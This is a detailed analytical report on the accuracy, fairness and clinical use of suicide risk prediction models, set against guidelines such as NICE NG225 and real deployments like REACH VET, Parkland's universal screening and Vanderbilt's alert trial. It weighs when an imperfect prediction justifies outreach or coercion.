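The 2025 review seems to have recorded this study incorrectly. It lists a PPV of 2.5%, which is the figure for the screening, not for either model. It also lists a specificity of 72%, although the visit data imply about 96% for the screening. The pooled result for self-harm draws on 20 cohort estimates, so one wrong entry should have little effect on it.

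A high AUC for all patients together can also hide failures in smaller groups, because it mostly reflects performance in the largest group. In a study by Coley and colleagues (2021), one model identified 41% of the visits that preceded a suicide among White patients, but only 3% among Black patients and 7% among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, according to MDedge.

### Whether algorithms beat scales

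Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than traditional risk scales and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They found a positive predictive value of 6% for suicide, close to the 5.5% that Carter and colleagues found for scales. But both values also depend on the base rate of suicide in the groups studied.

Likelihood ratios allow a better comparison. The high-risk categories in the 2016 meta-analysis had a ratio of 2.7, against 9.9 for machine learning. At the review's base rate of 0.7%, a ratio of 2.7 would give a PPV of about 2%, rather than the 6% for machine learning. Part of the difference comes from the stricter cut-offs in the newer studies. If the older categories were based on scores with a bell-shaped distribution, moving their cut-off to 95% specificity would leave a sensitivity of about 25%, well below the 45% for machine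 learning. The pooled results therefore suggest that machine learning improves on scales, though the interval around the ratio of 9.9 runs from 3.8 to 21.9.

The patients also differ. Many of the algorithms ranked general populations or all the patients of a health system, which is easier than ranking people already in psychiatric care. The table shows four of the review's cohort studies of suicide.

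| Patients | Follow-up | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranians who had attempted suicide | Over 1 year | 53% | 70% | 1.8 | 14% |
| Danes after a psychiatric hospital stay | 30 days | 52% | 82% | 2.9 | 0.3% |
| US veterans in psychiatric hospital | 180 days | 45% | 96% | 12.3 | 1.6% |
| US patients at mental health visits | 90 days | 48% | 96% | 11.0 | 0.3% |

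The Iranian model has the highest PPV despite having the lowest likelihood ratio, because 8.4% of its patients died by suicide. Both it and the Danish model did about as well as an ordinary scale. The veterans' model, TransformEHR, did much better in patients who are also at high risk. It uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to analyse the sequence of entries in a patient's record. Some models for high-risk patients are therefore no better than scales, but this is not true of all of them.

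The closest published reply, *Risks and benefits of probabilistic suicide risk tools*, responds to a similar critique by Cockburn and Large. In it, Fazel, Runeson and colleagues defend OxSATS, a model they developed from data on 53,172 people who had gone to hospital after self-harm. OxSATS uses 11 factors to estimate the probability of suicide and had an AUC of about 0.77 in a region whose data were not used to develop it. They argue that sensitivity and PPV are poor tests of such a tool because both depend on a cut-off, and OxSATS has no fixed one. They consider the most important test to be calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) had already described some criticisms of risk tools as outdated.

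The point about cut-offs is sound, and it applies to Spittal's review, where the sensitivity of 45% partly reflects the choice to flag so few people. But good calibration doesn't make a model informative. A model that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated for the group but couldn't show who was at higher risk. Fazel and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 82% at OxSATS's main cut-off without the specificity needed to judge it. Their result weakens the case for complicated algorithms, since a traditional statistical model with 11 factors came close to the average AUC for machine learning.

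Xiao, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide Risk Models Are Ready—Our Health Systems Are Not*, are more optimistic than Spittal's group. They argue that the models are advancing faster than the shared systems hospitals need to evaluate, choose and maintain them. The different outcomes for the two models at the Apache unit support the need for such systems, but they also suggest that a model can be called "ready" only for a place where someone has tested it.

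### Models published in 2026

In September 2026 Orygen, an Australian youth mental health institute, announced what it described as an accurate model for finding the children most likely to make a first suicide attempt. *Machine Learning Prediction of First Suicide Attempts in Early Adolescence* (Nguyen, Dwyer and colleagues, 2026) used data on 660 American children aged 9 or 10 who had suicidal thoughts but had never attempted suicide. Over four years, 83 of them did. The team started with 187 possible predictors, trained the model on data from 14 research sites and tested it on data from seven others.

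At the test sites, the model had an AUC of 0.75 (interval 0.68 to 0.83), a sensitivity of 65%, a specificity of 69% and a PPV of 23%. That is a good result for a difficult comparison, because all the children already had suicidal thoughts. Brain scans did not improve prediction, so the final model leaves them out, which makes it easier to use. But the likelihood ratio is only 2.1, about the same as for many rating scales, and the PPV is fairly high mainly because 13% of the children made an attempt. The seven test sites belonged to the same study as the others and used the same questions, so an ordinary clinic would be a harder test.

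In Orygen's *New AI model can predict children at highest risk* (2026), the lead author says current prediction is "only slightly better than chance". This again compares a combined model with what is probably the average for single risk factors. A more informative baseline would be a simple rule based on, for example, past self-harm and the severity of suicidal thoughts, applied to the same children. Both are among the model's main predictors, and the other 185 candidate predictors may not add much.

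*A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* reports an AUC of 0.84 for young patients with depression. Among the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 20% attempted suicide, compared with 3.6% of the rest, so this group accounted for about 38% of the attempts. The relative risk of 5.5 has an interval from 1.4 to 22, so the true difference could be small or very large. The researchers also selected models partly by requiring an AUC above 0.8 in both the training and the testing data. The test data therefore influenced the choice of model, and the reported AUC is probably somewhat too high. Of the seven algorithms they tried, the more complex ones, including random forests and deep learning, lost accuracy in external validation.

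### Reading notes and conversations

Language models can use information that most records-based models ignore, such as a clinician's notes on a visit or a person's messages to a chatbot. Detecting that a text expresses suicidal thoughts or describes an attempt is easily confused with the harder task of predicting that someone will later attempt suicide. Developers can check detection by asking people to read the same text, but checking a prediction requires following the person over time.

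The 2025 review includes Guardian-BERT, a language model that analysed the notes of 778 Spanish psychiatric patients, 18% of whom had received treatment for self-harm. It had a sensitivity of 91%, a specificity of 97% and a likelihood ratio of 30.5. If the notes included clinicians' accounts of the self-harm, the model may mostly have found descriptions of past events. That would still be useful for counting cases or alerting a new doctor to a patient's history.

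Studies that used notes to predict later events had more ordinary results. Carson and colleagues combined notes with other records to predict self-harm within 90 days among young psychiatric inpatients, with a likelihood ratio of 3.4. Tsui and colleagues also combined notes with other records, to predict first suicide attempts in hospital patients, and their ratio was 3.2. Both teams used older text-processing methods, so current language models might do better. Carson's test group of 558 contained only about ten cases, too few for a precise estimate.

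The best-known figures for chatbots come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that 91% of a new model's answers in difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. Neither figure measures prediction, because OpenAI did not report which users later attempted suicide.

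A program could perfectly recognize conversations that contain explicit signs of suicide risk and still be wrong about most of those users if it treated each conversation as a forecast of an attempt. In a rough calculation for a million users, the 0.15% who show such signs each week are 1,500 people. If users had the same risk as US adults in the federal survey, about 170 of the million would attempt suicide that week, and at the national death rate about three would die by it. Even if all of them were among the 1,500, at most 12% of that group would make an attempt that week and 0.2% would die. The real shares would be lower because some people never mention suicide to a chatbot.

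Offering a supportive reply or a crisis line number doesn't require such a forecast, since a person who writes about wanting to die needs a good answer either way. Calling the police or a relative is different, because it could harm the many users in no immediate danger. To find out how well conversations predict attempts, researchers would have to follow consenting users and record what happened to them, as the phone-survey study described in FAS Current did with its participants.

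## When an imperfect prediction can still guide care

England's national guidelines tell clinicians to stop sorting patients by predicted suicide risk. Some researchers reply that even a modest prediction can direct help to the people most likely to need it. Both sides accept roughly the same accuracy figures, so the dispute is mainly about what happens to patients after clinicians label them high or low risk.

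### Guidelines against sorting patients by risk

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England. NICE's *Self-harm*, a 2022 guideline also known as NG225, makes six recommendations about risk assessment. Four of them begin "Do not use":

| | To predict suicide or repeated self-harm | To decide who gets treatment or who goes home |
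|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment tools and scales | Do not use (1.6.1) | Do not use (1.6.2) |
| Global stratification "into low, medium or high risk" | Do not use (1.6.3) | Do not use (1.6.4) |

Staff should instead focus on the person's needs and how to support their safety, now and in the long term (1.6.5). Mental health professionals should also include a "risk formulation" in every psychosocial assessment (1.6.6), meaning an account of the person's safety in the context of their strengths and difficulties.

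NHS England went further in 2025. Its guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, calls static risk categories "unacceptable" and applies to all mental health practitioners in England, whether or not the patient has self-harmed. Of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact.

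The figure alone can't prove that risk categories don't work, though NHS England takes this "low-risk paradox" as proof. If staff rated 95% of all patients as low or no risk, the remaining 5% would account for 20% of the deaths, and their risk would be nearly five times everyone else's.

A better objection is that the labels can harm patients. Teismann and colleagues warn that patients labeled low risk may get no effective treatment and little or no follow-up after a hospital stay. Staff may restrict the movements of patients labeled high risk, postpone their trauma therapy, or refuse them access to some services. Nearly all of these high-risk patients would have survived anyway. The paper gives no figures for how often either harm occurs.

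NICE's case also rests largely on judgement. According to NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the guideline committee agreed that using inaccurate tools to ration care could lead to more self-harm and distress. It also agreed that the harms of risk categories, such as the impression that risk never changes, outweigh their usefulness as shorthand between staff. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that the committee drew strong conclusions from a review that included very little evidence.

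Clinicians in England still have to make some judgement of risk. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, which reports similar advice in Australia and New Zealand, argues that a risk formulation draws on much the same factors as the old tools. It suggests that this ambiguity may help explain why the old assessments persist. NHS England itself advises staff to tell colleagues how worried they are and over what period, for example that they are very concerned about someone's safety today. This is more useful than "high risk" because it refers to a particular day, but it is still partly a prediction.

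American guidance is less uniform. According to Spittal and colleagues, the US Preventive Services Task Force has not endorsed suicide risk screening by primary care doctors, but the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends asking every patient over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts.

### Assessing needs, severity and capacity

Teismann and colleagues describe three ways to assess a suicidal patient without estimating the chance of suicide. In a needs-based assessment, the clinician tries to understand what caused the crisis, what keeps it going and what would help the patient feel safer. One method is a narrative interview, in which the patient tells the story of the crisis, starting from where they feel it began. It usually takes about ten minutes.

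An initial study found that suicidal ideation fell more after a narrative interview than after a standard risk assessment. In a later meta-analysis, CBT that included a narrative assessment reduced suicide attempts compared with control treatment, while CBT without one had no significant effect. The two sets of trials could have differed in other ways, so the narrative assessment may not explain the difference. In CAMS, another needs-based method, patient and clinician plan treatment together around the patient's own reasons for living and dying. Studies show that CAMS reduces ideation, but they have not yet shown that it prevents attempts.

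NICE also found that patients who received a specialist psychosocial assessment harmed themselves less often over the next 12 months. Its advice on what the assessment should contain relies mostly on committee members' experience, because the studies were few and of poor quality. A needs-based assessment also provides no rule for when to act or which patient to see first.

A severity-based assessment describes the patient's present state, including how often suicidal thoughts come, how well the patient can control them, and how close the patient has come to acting. More severe states call for more care. Teismann and colleagues compare this approach with how doctors respond to chest pain, which they take seriously without first calculating who will die. But most severely suicidal patients will not die in the near future, and some patients who do die will have seemed less severe. Severity is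 therefore no better a basis for detaining people than a risk score.

One Australian service, Gold Coast Mental Health and Specialist Services, replaced risk categories with a mix of needs-based and severity-based assessment. Teismann and colleagues report that this change was associated with a 35% reduction in patients returning after a suicide attempt. The reduction is large, but it comes from one service, and other changes in care or differences between patients could account for some of it.

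Large and Ryan proposed a capacity-based approach to coercion. Clinicians ask whether the patient can understand the relevant information, apply it to their own situation, weigh the options and express a consistent choice. They may impose treatment only on a patient who lacks this capacity, so a patient who can do all four may refuse admission even if the risk seems high.

Assessing capacity gives clinicians a decision rule, which a needs-based assessment lacks, but the rule rests on a value judgement about autonomy as well as on evidence. It is also hard to apply, because hopelessness and extreme psychological pain can distort how a person weighs the future, and clinicians disagree about when the distortion amounts to a loss of capacity. Teismann and colleagues suggest using all three approaches in one conversation. Needs would guide the choice of treatment, severity would guide how intensive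 it is, and capacity would guide any use of compulsion.

### Half the suicides after 5% of visits

A health system with millions of outpatients can't use any of these approaches to decide whom to contact first. Supporters of prediction models cite a 2018 study by Gregory Simon and colleagues. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* reports that the study covered nearly 3 million patients and 20 million visits in seven US health systems. The researchers identified 24,133 suicide attempts and 1,240 suicides within 90 days of a visit. The 5% of mental health visits with the highest predicted risk preceded 43% of the attempts and 48% of the suicides.

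The absolute risks depend on how common the outcomes are. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* gives 90-day rates of 0.65% for attempts and 0.023% for suicides after mental health visits. The table applies these rates and Simon's percentages to 100,000 visits.

| | Visits | Followed by an attempt | Followed by suicide |
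|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% by predicted risk | 5,000 | 280 (5.6%) | 11 (0.22%) |
| Other 95% | 95,000 | 370 (0.39%) | 12 (0.013%) |

An attempt was about 14 times as likely after a flagged visit as after an unflagged one. If staff can contact only 5,000 people, they would reach more than eight times as many future attempters by using the model as by choosing at random. However, the table counts visits, not people. A person who comes every week may have a dozen visits before a single attempt, so the figures for people would be somewhat different.

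The same table shows why the flag can't justify coercion. About 94% of the flagged visits were not followed by a suicide attempt, and 99.8% were not followed by a suicide. Offering help in all 5,000 cases can be reasonable if it does little harm to the people who were not going to attempt suicide in that period, but detention would seriously harm thousands of them.

### When a flag is worth acting on

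A simple inequality makes this comparison explicit. Acting on a flag is worthwhile when

PPV × B > (1 − PPV) × H + C

B is the average benefit to a flagged person who would otherwise have the outcome, H is the harm to a flagged person who would not, and C is the cost of the response for each person. Rearranging gives the lowest PPV that justifies the response:

PPV > (H + C) / (B + H)

Suppose preventing one suicide attempt is worth 1,000 points, phone calls prevent one attempt in five, and compulsory admission prevents half. B is then 200 for phone calls and 500 for compulsory admission. The other values are also invented.

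| Response | B | H | C | PPV needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls that mildly annoy people | 200 | 1 | 4 | 2.5% |
| Phone calls that upset people | 200 | 10 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Compulsory admission | 500 | 100 | 50 | 25% |

At a positive predictive value (PPV) of 5.6%, only the mildly annoying calls are worthwhile. Compulsory admission would need a PPV of about 14% to be worthwhile, even if it prevented every attempt.

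The second row matters because an offer of help may do more harm than its designers expect. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) described the plan for a trial of two outreach programmes for outpatients whose answers on a routine depression questionnaire suggested a risk of suicide. The results, published in 2022, showed that neither programme reduced self-harm, and that patients offered a short online course in coping skills harmed themselves more often than patients in usual care. Even a cheap, voluntary offer therefore needs testing before anyone assigns it an H near zero.

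Patients and clinicians also weigh these harms differently. Seyedsalehi and Fazel give the example of a patient with strong social support, for whom a clinician might reasonably want a higher predicted risk before suggesting admission. They therefore prefer tools that estimate a probability to tools that assign a category. Probabilities also help because the PPV is an average over everyone flagged. A person just above the cut-off has a lower risk than that average, so a response may be worthwhile for the group but not for that person.

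To compare a model with simpler policies, they recommend calculating its net benefit:

net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of people or visits, and t is the PPV needed. At the 2.5% PPV needed for phone calls, Simon's top 5% has a net benefit equal to finding 159 attempts per 100,000 visits with no false alarms. Calling nobody scores zero, and calling after every visit scores about −1,900, so using the model is the best of the three policies. At the 25% PPV needed for compulsory admission, the model scores about −1,290, which is much worse than admitting nobody.

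Health economists have used estimates of money and health instead of invented points. *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients* puts the PPV threshold for follow-up contact at 0.07% for suicides and 0.8% for attempts, and the threshold for CBT at 0.2% and 1.7%. The flagged visits in Simon's study exceed all four thresholds and the unflagged visits exceed none, although more of the unflagged patients would qualify over a period longer than 90 days. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also cite a modelling study of OxMIS, a tool for people with severe mental illness. In the model, giving extra care to patients whose predicted risk of suicide was above 1% saved money and slightly improved health compared with usual care in England. All of these results assume that the extra care works.

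The thresholds also help explain why the two sides disagree. NG225 covers people who have self-harmed, and published estimates of their risk of suicide in the following year range from about 0.5% to 2%. As a group they already exceed both thresholds for suicide, so a clinic has little reason to withhold follow-up from those who score low. Most ordinary outpatients fall below the thresholds, and a model can identify a minority who don't. NICE's advice therefore suits the patients it was written for, but it is a weaker argument against using a model to offer extra contact in a large outpatient population.

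### What happened when health systems used the tools

Three American programmes have published results from use in practice. Each reached or identified more patients, but only one produced evidence of fewer suicide attempts, and none has shown fewer deaths.

| Programme | More people identified or more care | Fewer attempts | Fewer suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH VET (veterans) | Yes | Probably | No detectable change |
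| Pop-up alerts at Vanderbilt | Yes | No attempts in either group | No data |
| Universal screening at Parkland | Yes | No data | No data |

The REACH VET programme uses the US veterans' model to flag the 0.1% of patients at highest predicted risk. Every month, a coordinator at each facility passes the names to the patients' clinicians, who review each patient's care and contact them to offer help such as a safety plan. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, studied 173,313 patients. By the end of 2018, staff were trying to contact 86% of flagged patients and reaching 71% of those.

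People enter the top 0.1% when they are doing badly, so many would improve without help. To allow for this, the researchers compared the top tier with patients just below it, and the programme's first two years with an earlier period when nobody acted on the scores. The table shows how the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt changed from the six months before they entered a tier to the six months after.

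| | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

Attempts therefore fell by 2 percentage points more than expected from these comparisons. After adjustment for age and sex, the estimate rose to 5 points (interval 3 to 6). That large a change is surprising because the top tiers in the two periods differed by less than half a year in average age and by one percentage point in the share of men. The smaller estimate seems safer. Even that may overstate the programme's effect, since the groups' attempt rates were following slightly different trends before anyone was flagged. Patients in the programme also had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to receive a new safety plan.

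Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the follow-up to two years and found no effect on deaths. The hazard ratio for suicide was 1.25 at 12 months (interval 0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 at 24 months (0.68 to 1.24). The two-year result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of about a quarter in suicides. Before the programme, 0.25% of top-tier patients died by suicide within six months, so outreach that prevented a fifth of those deaths would save one life for every 2,000 patients flagged. Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients.

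The Department of Veterans Affairs launched a second version of the model in 2025. Government Executive (2025) describes earlier reporting that the original model treated being a white man as a stronger sign of risk than some other factors. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the new version adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and drops race and ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide* reports better identification of cases and equitable performance across groups, but no effect on patients' outcomes.

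*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of alerts that Vanderbilt researchers ran in neurology clinics, which do not routinely ask about suicide. The trial covered 596 visits by patients whose predicted risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days was at least 2%. Clinicians decided to screen the patient in 42% of visits with a pop-up window and 4% of visits with a less obtrusive icon. They documented an assessment in 22% and 4% of visits respectively, compared with 8% in the same clinics a year earlier.

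No patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or suicidal thoughts in the next 30 days, so the trial can't show whether alerts prevent attempts. The average predicted risk was about 3.3%, which would mean roughly 20 attempts after 596 visits. The records may have missed some attempts, but the predicted risks were probably much too high for these clinics. Clinicians who keep seeing false alarms are likely to start dismissing the alerts.

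Parkland Health in Dallas has screened patients in all its departments for suicide risk since February 2015, without using a prediction model. Psychiatric News' *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (2026) summarizes a study of 5.2 million encounters in the five years before and after the change. Staff identified suicide risk in 0.7% of the earlier encounters and 3.5% of the later ones. In outpatient clinics the share rose from 0.04% to 1.6%, but among Spanish-speaking patients it stayed below 1%. Some of the overall increase may come from people who visited often, and from the 2018 closure of a nearby psychiatric facility, which sent more patients to Parkland.

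The study counts people identified by screening, not suicide attempts or deaths. *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use for predicting suicidal events* states that screening alone does not reduce later suicidal behaviour. This is plausible because a positive answer helps only if effective care follows. Parkland's researchers note that follow-up evaluations of people who are not in immediate danger require resources.

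### Help that does not depend on a prediction

A service can offer some measures, such as a safety plan, to every patient. A safety plan is a short document that the patient and clinician write together. NHS England's example lists the patient's warning signs, ways of coping alone, people and places that offer distraction, people to ask for help, and professional contacts. The last step is to make the patient's surroundings safer. Teismann and colleagues report clear evidence from initial studies that brief safety planning reduces repeat suicide attempts, even when it takes place in an emergency department.

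Limiting access to lethal means can protect people whom no assessment would have flagged, including those who go from thought to action within minutes. Teismann and colleagues recommend discussing it even when there is no time for a full safety plan, but making the decision jointly, because imposing it can damage the patient's trust. Wise (2026), in *Gun Access and Suicide Risk*, argues that laws on access save more lives than risk assessment. General rules on access and storage don't require individual prediction, although "red flag" laws, one of Wise's examples, do because a court has to decide that a particular person is dangerous.

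Whether to offer help to everyone or only to flagged patients depends on the resources it takes as well as how well it works. If a brief intervention prevents one attempt in five, offering it after all 100,000 visits in the earlier table would prevent 130 attempts, or one for every 770 offers. Offering it only after the 5,000 flagged visits would prevent 56, or one for every 90 offers. Universal help prevents more than twice as many attempts but takes 20 times as many offers, so it is easier to justify for leaflets and safe storage rules than for a course of therapy.

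NICE faced the same constraint with aftercare. It found that early contact after self-harm improved engagement with services and might reduce attempts. Its committee thought contact within 48 hours would be ideal for everyone, but because services lack the staff, it reserved that standard for people with ongoing safety concerns. Services still have to judge whose need is most urgent, even without risk categories.

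### What a new tool should report

Developers of a new tool should test it against a simple rule in the same patients. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide* found that complexity does not always help. In the invented test below, each method flags 500 of 10,000 patients from clinics whose data were not used to build the model. Within 90 days, 100 of the 10,000 attempt suicide.

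| | Simple rule: attempt or suicidal thoughts in the past year | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts found | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| PPV | 6% | 8% |
| Attempts found in the majority group | 24 of 80 | 37 of 80 |
| Attempts found in a minority group | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

A reader can use this table to decide whether finding ten more attempts is worth the cost of the model. It gives the PPV at the cut-off staff will use, states the time window, and comes from an external validation. It also shows that the model does worse than the simple rule in the minority group, which a single AUC would not show. Real models can also perform much worse for minority patients, as Coley and colleagues found in a study reported by MDedge. Leaving race out of a model, as the new REACH VET does, doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, so developers have to count the errors in each group. If the tool gives probabilities,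 they should also report how many attempts it predicted and how many occurred.

The effect on patients is the hardest result to obtain. When Seyedsalehi and Fazel reviewed the field in 2024, they knew of no prospective trial that had measured the impact of a suicide prediction model. If 5.6% of flagged patients attempt suicide within 90 days and the care prompted by the tool prevents a fifth of those attempts, a trial needs about 16,000 flagged patients, half of them in usual care, for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. To detect the same proportional reduction in suicide deaths, at a rate of 0.22%, it would need more than 400,000. A large health system could run the trial of attempts alone, but a trial of deaths would require many systems to use the same tool and pool their results.
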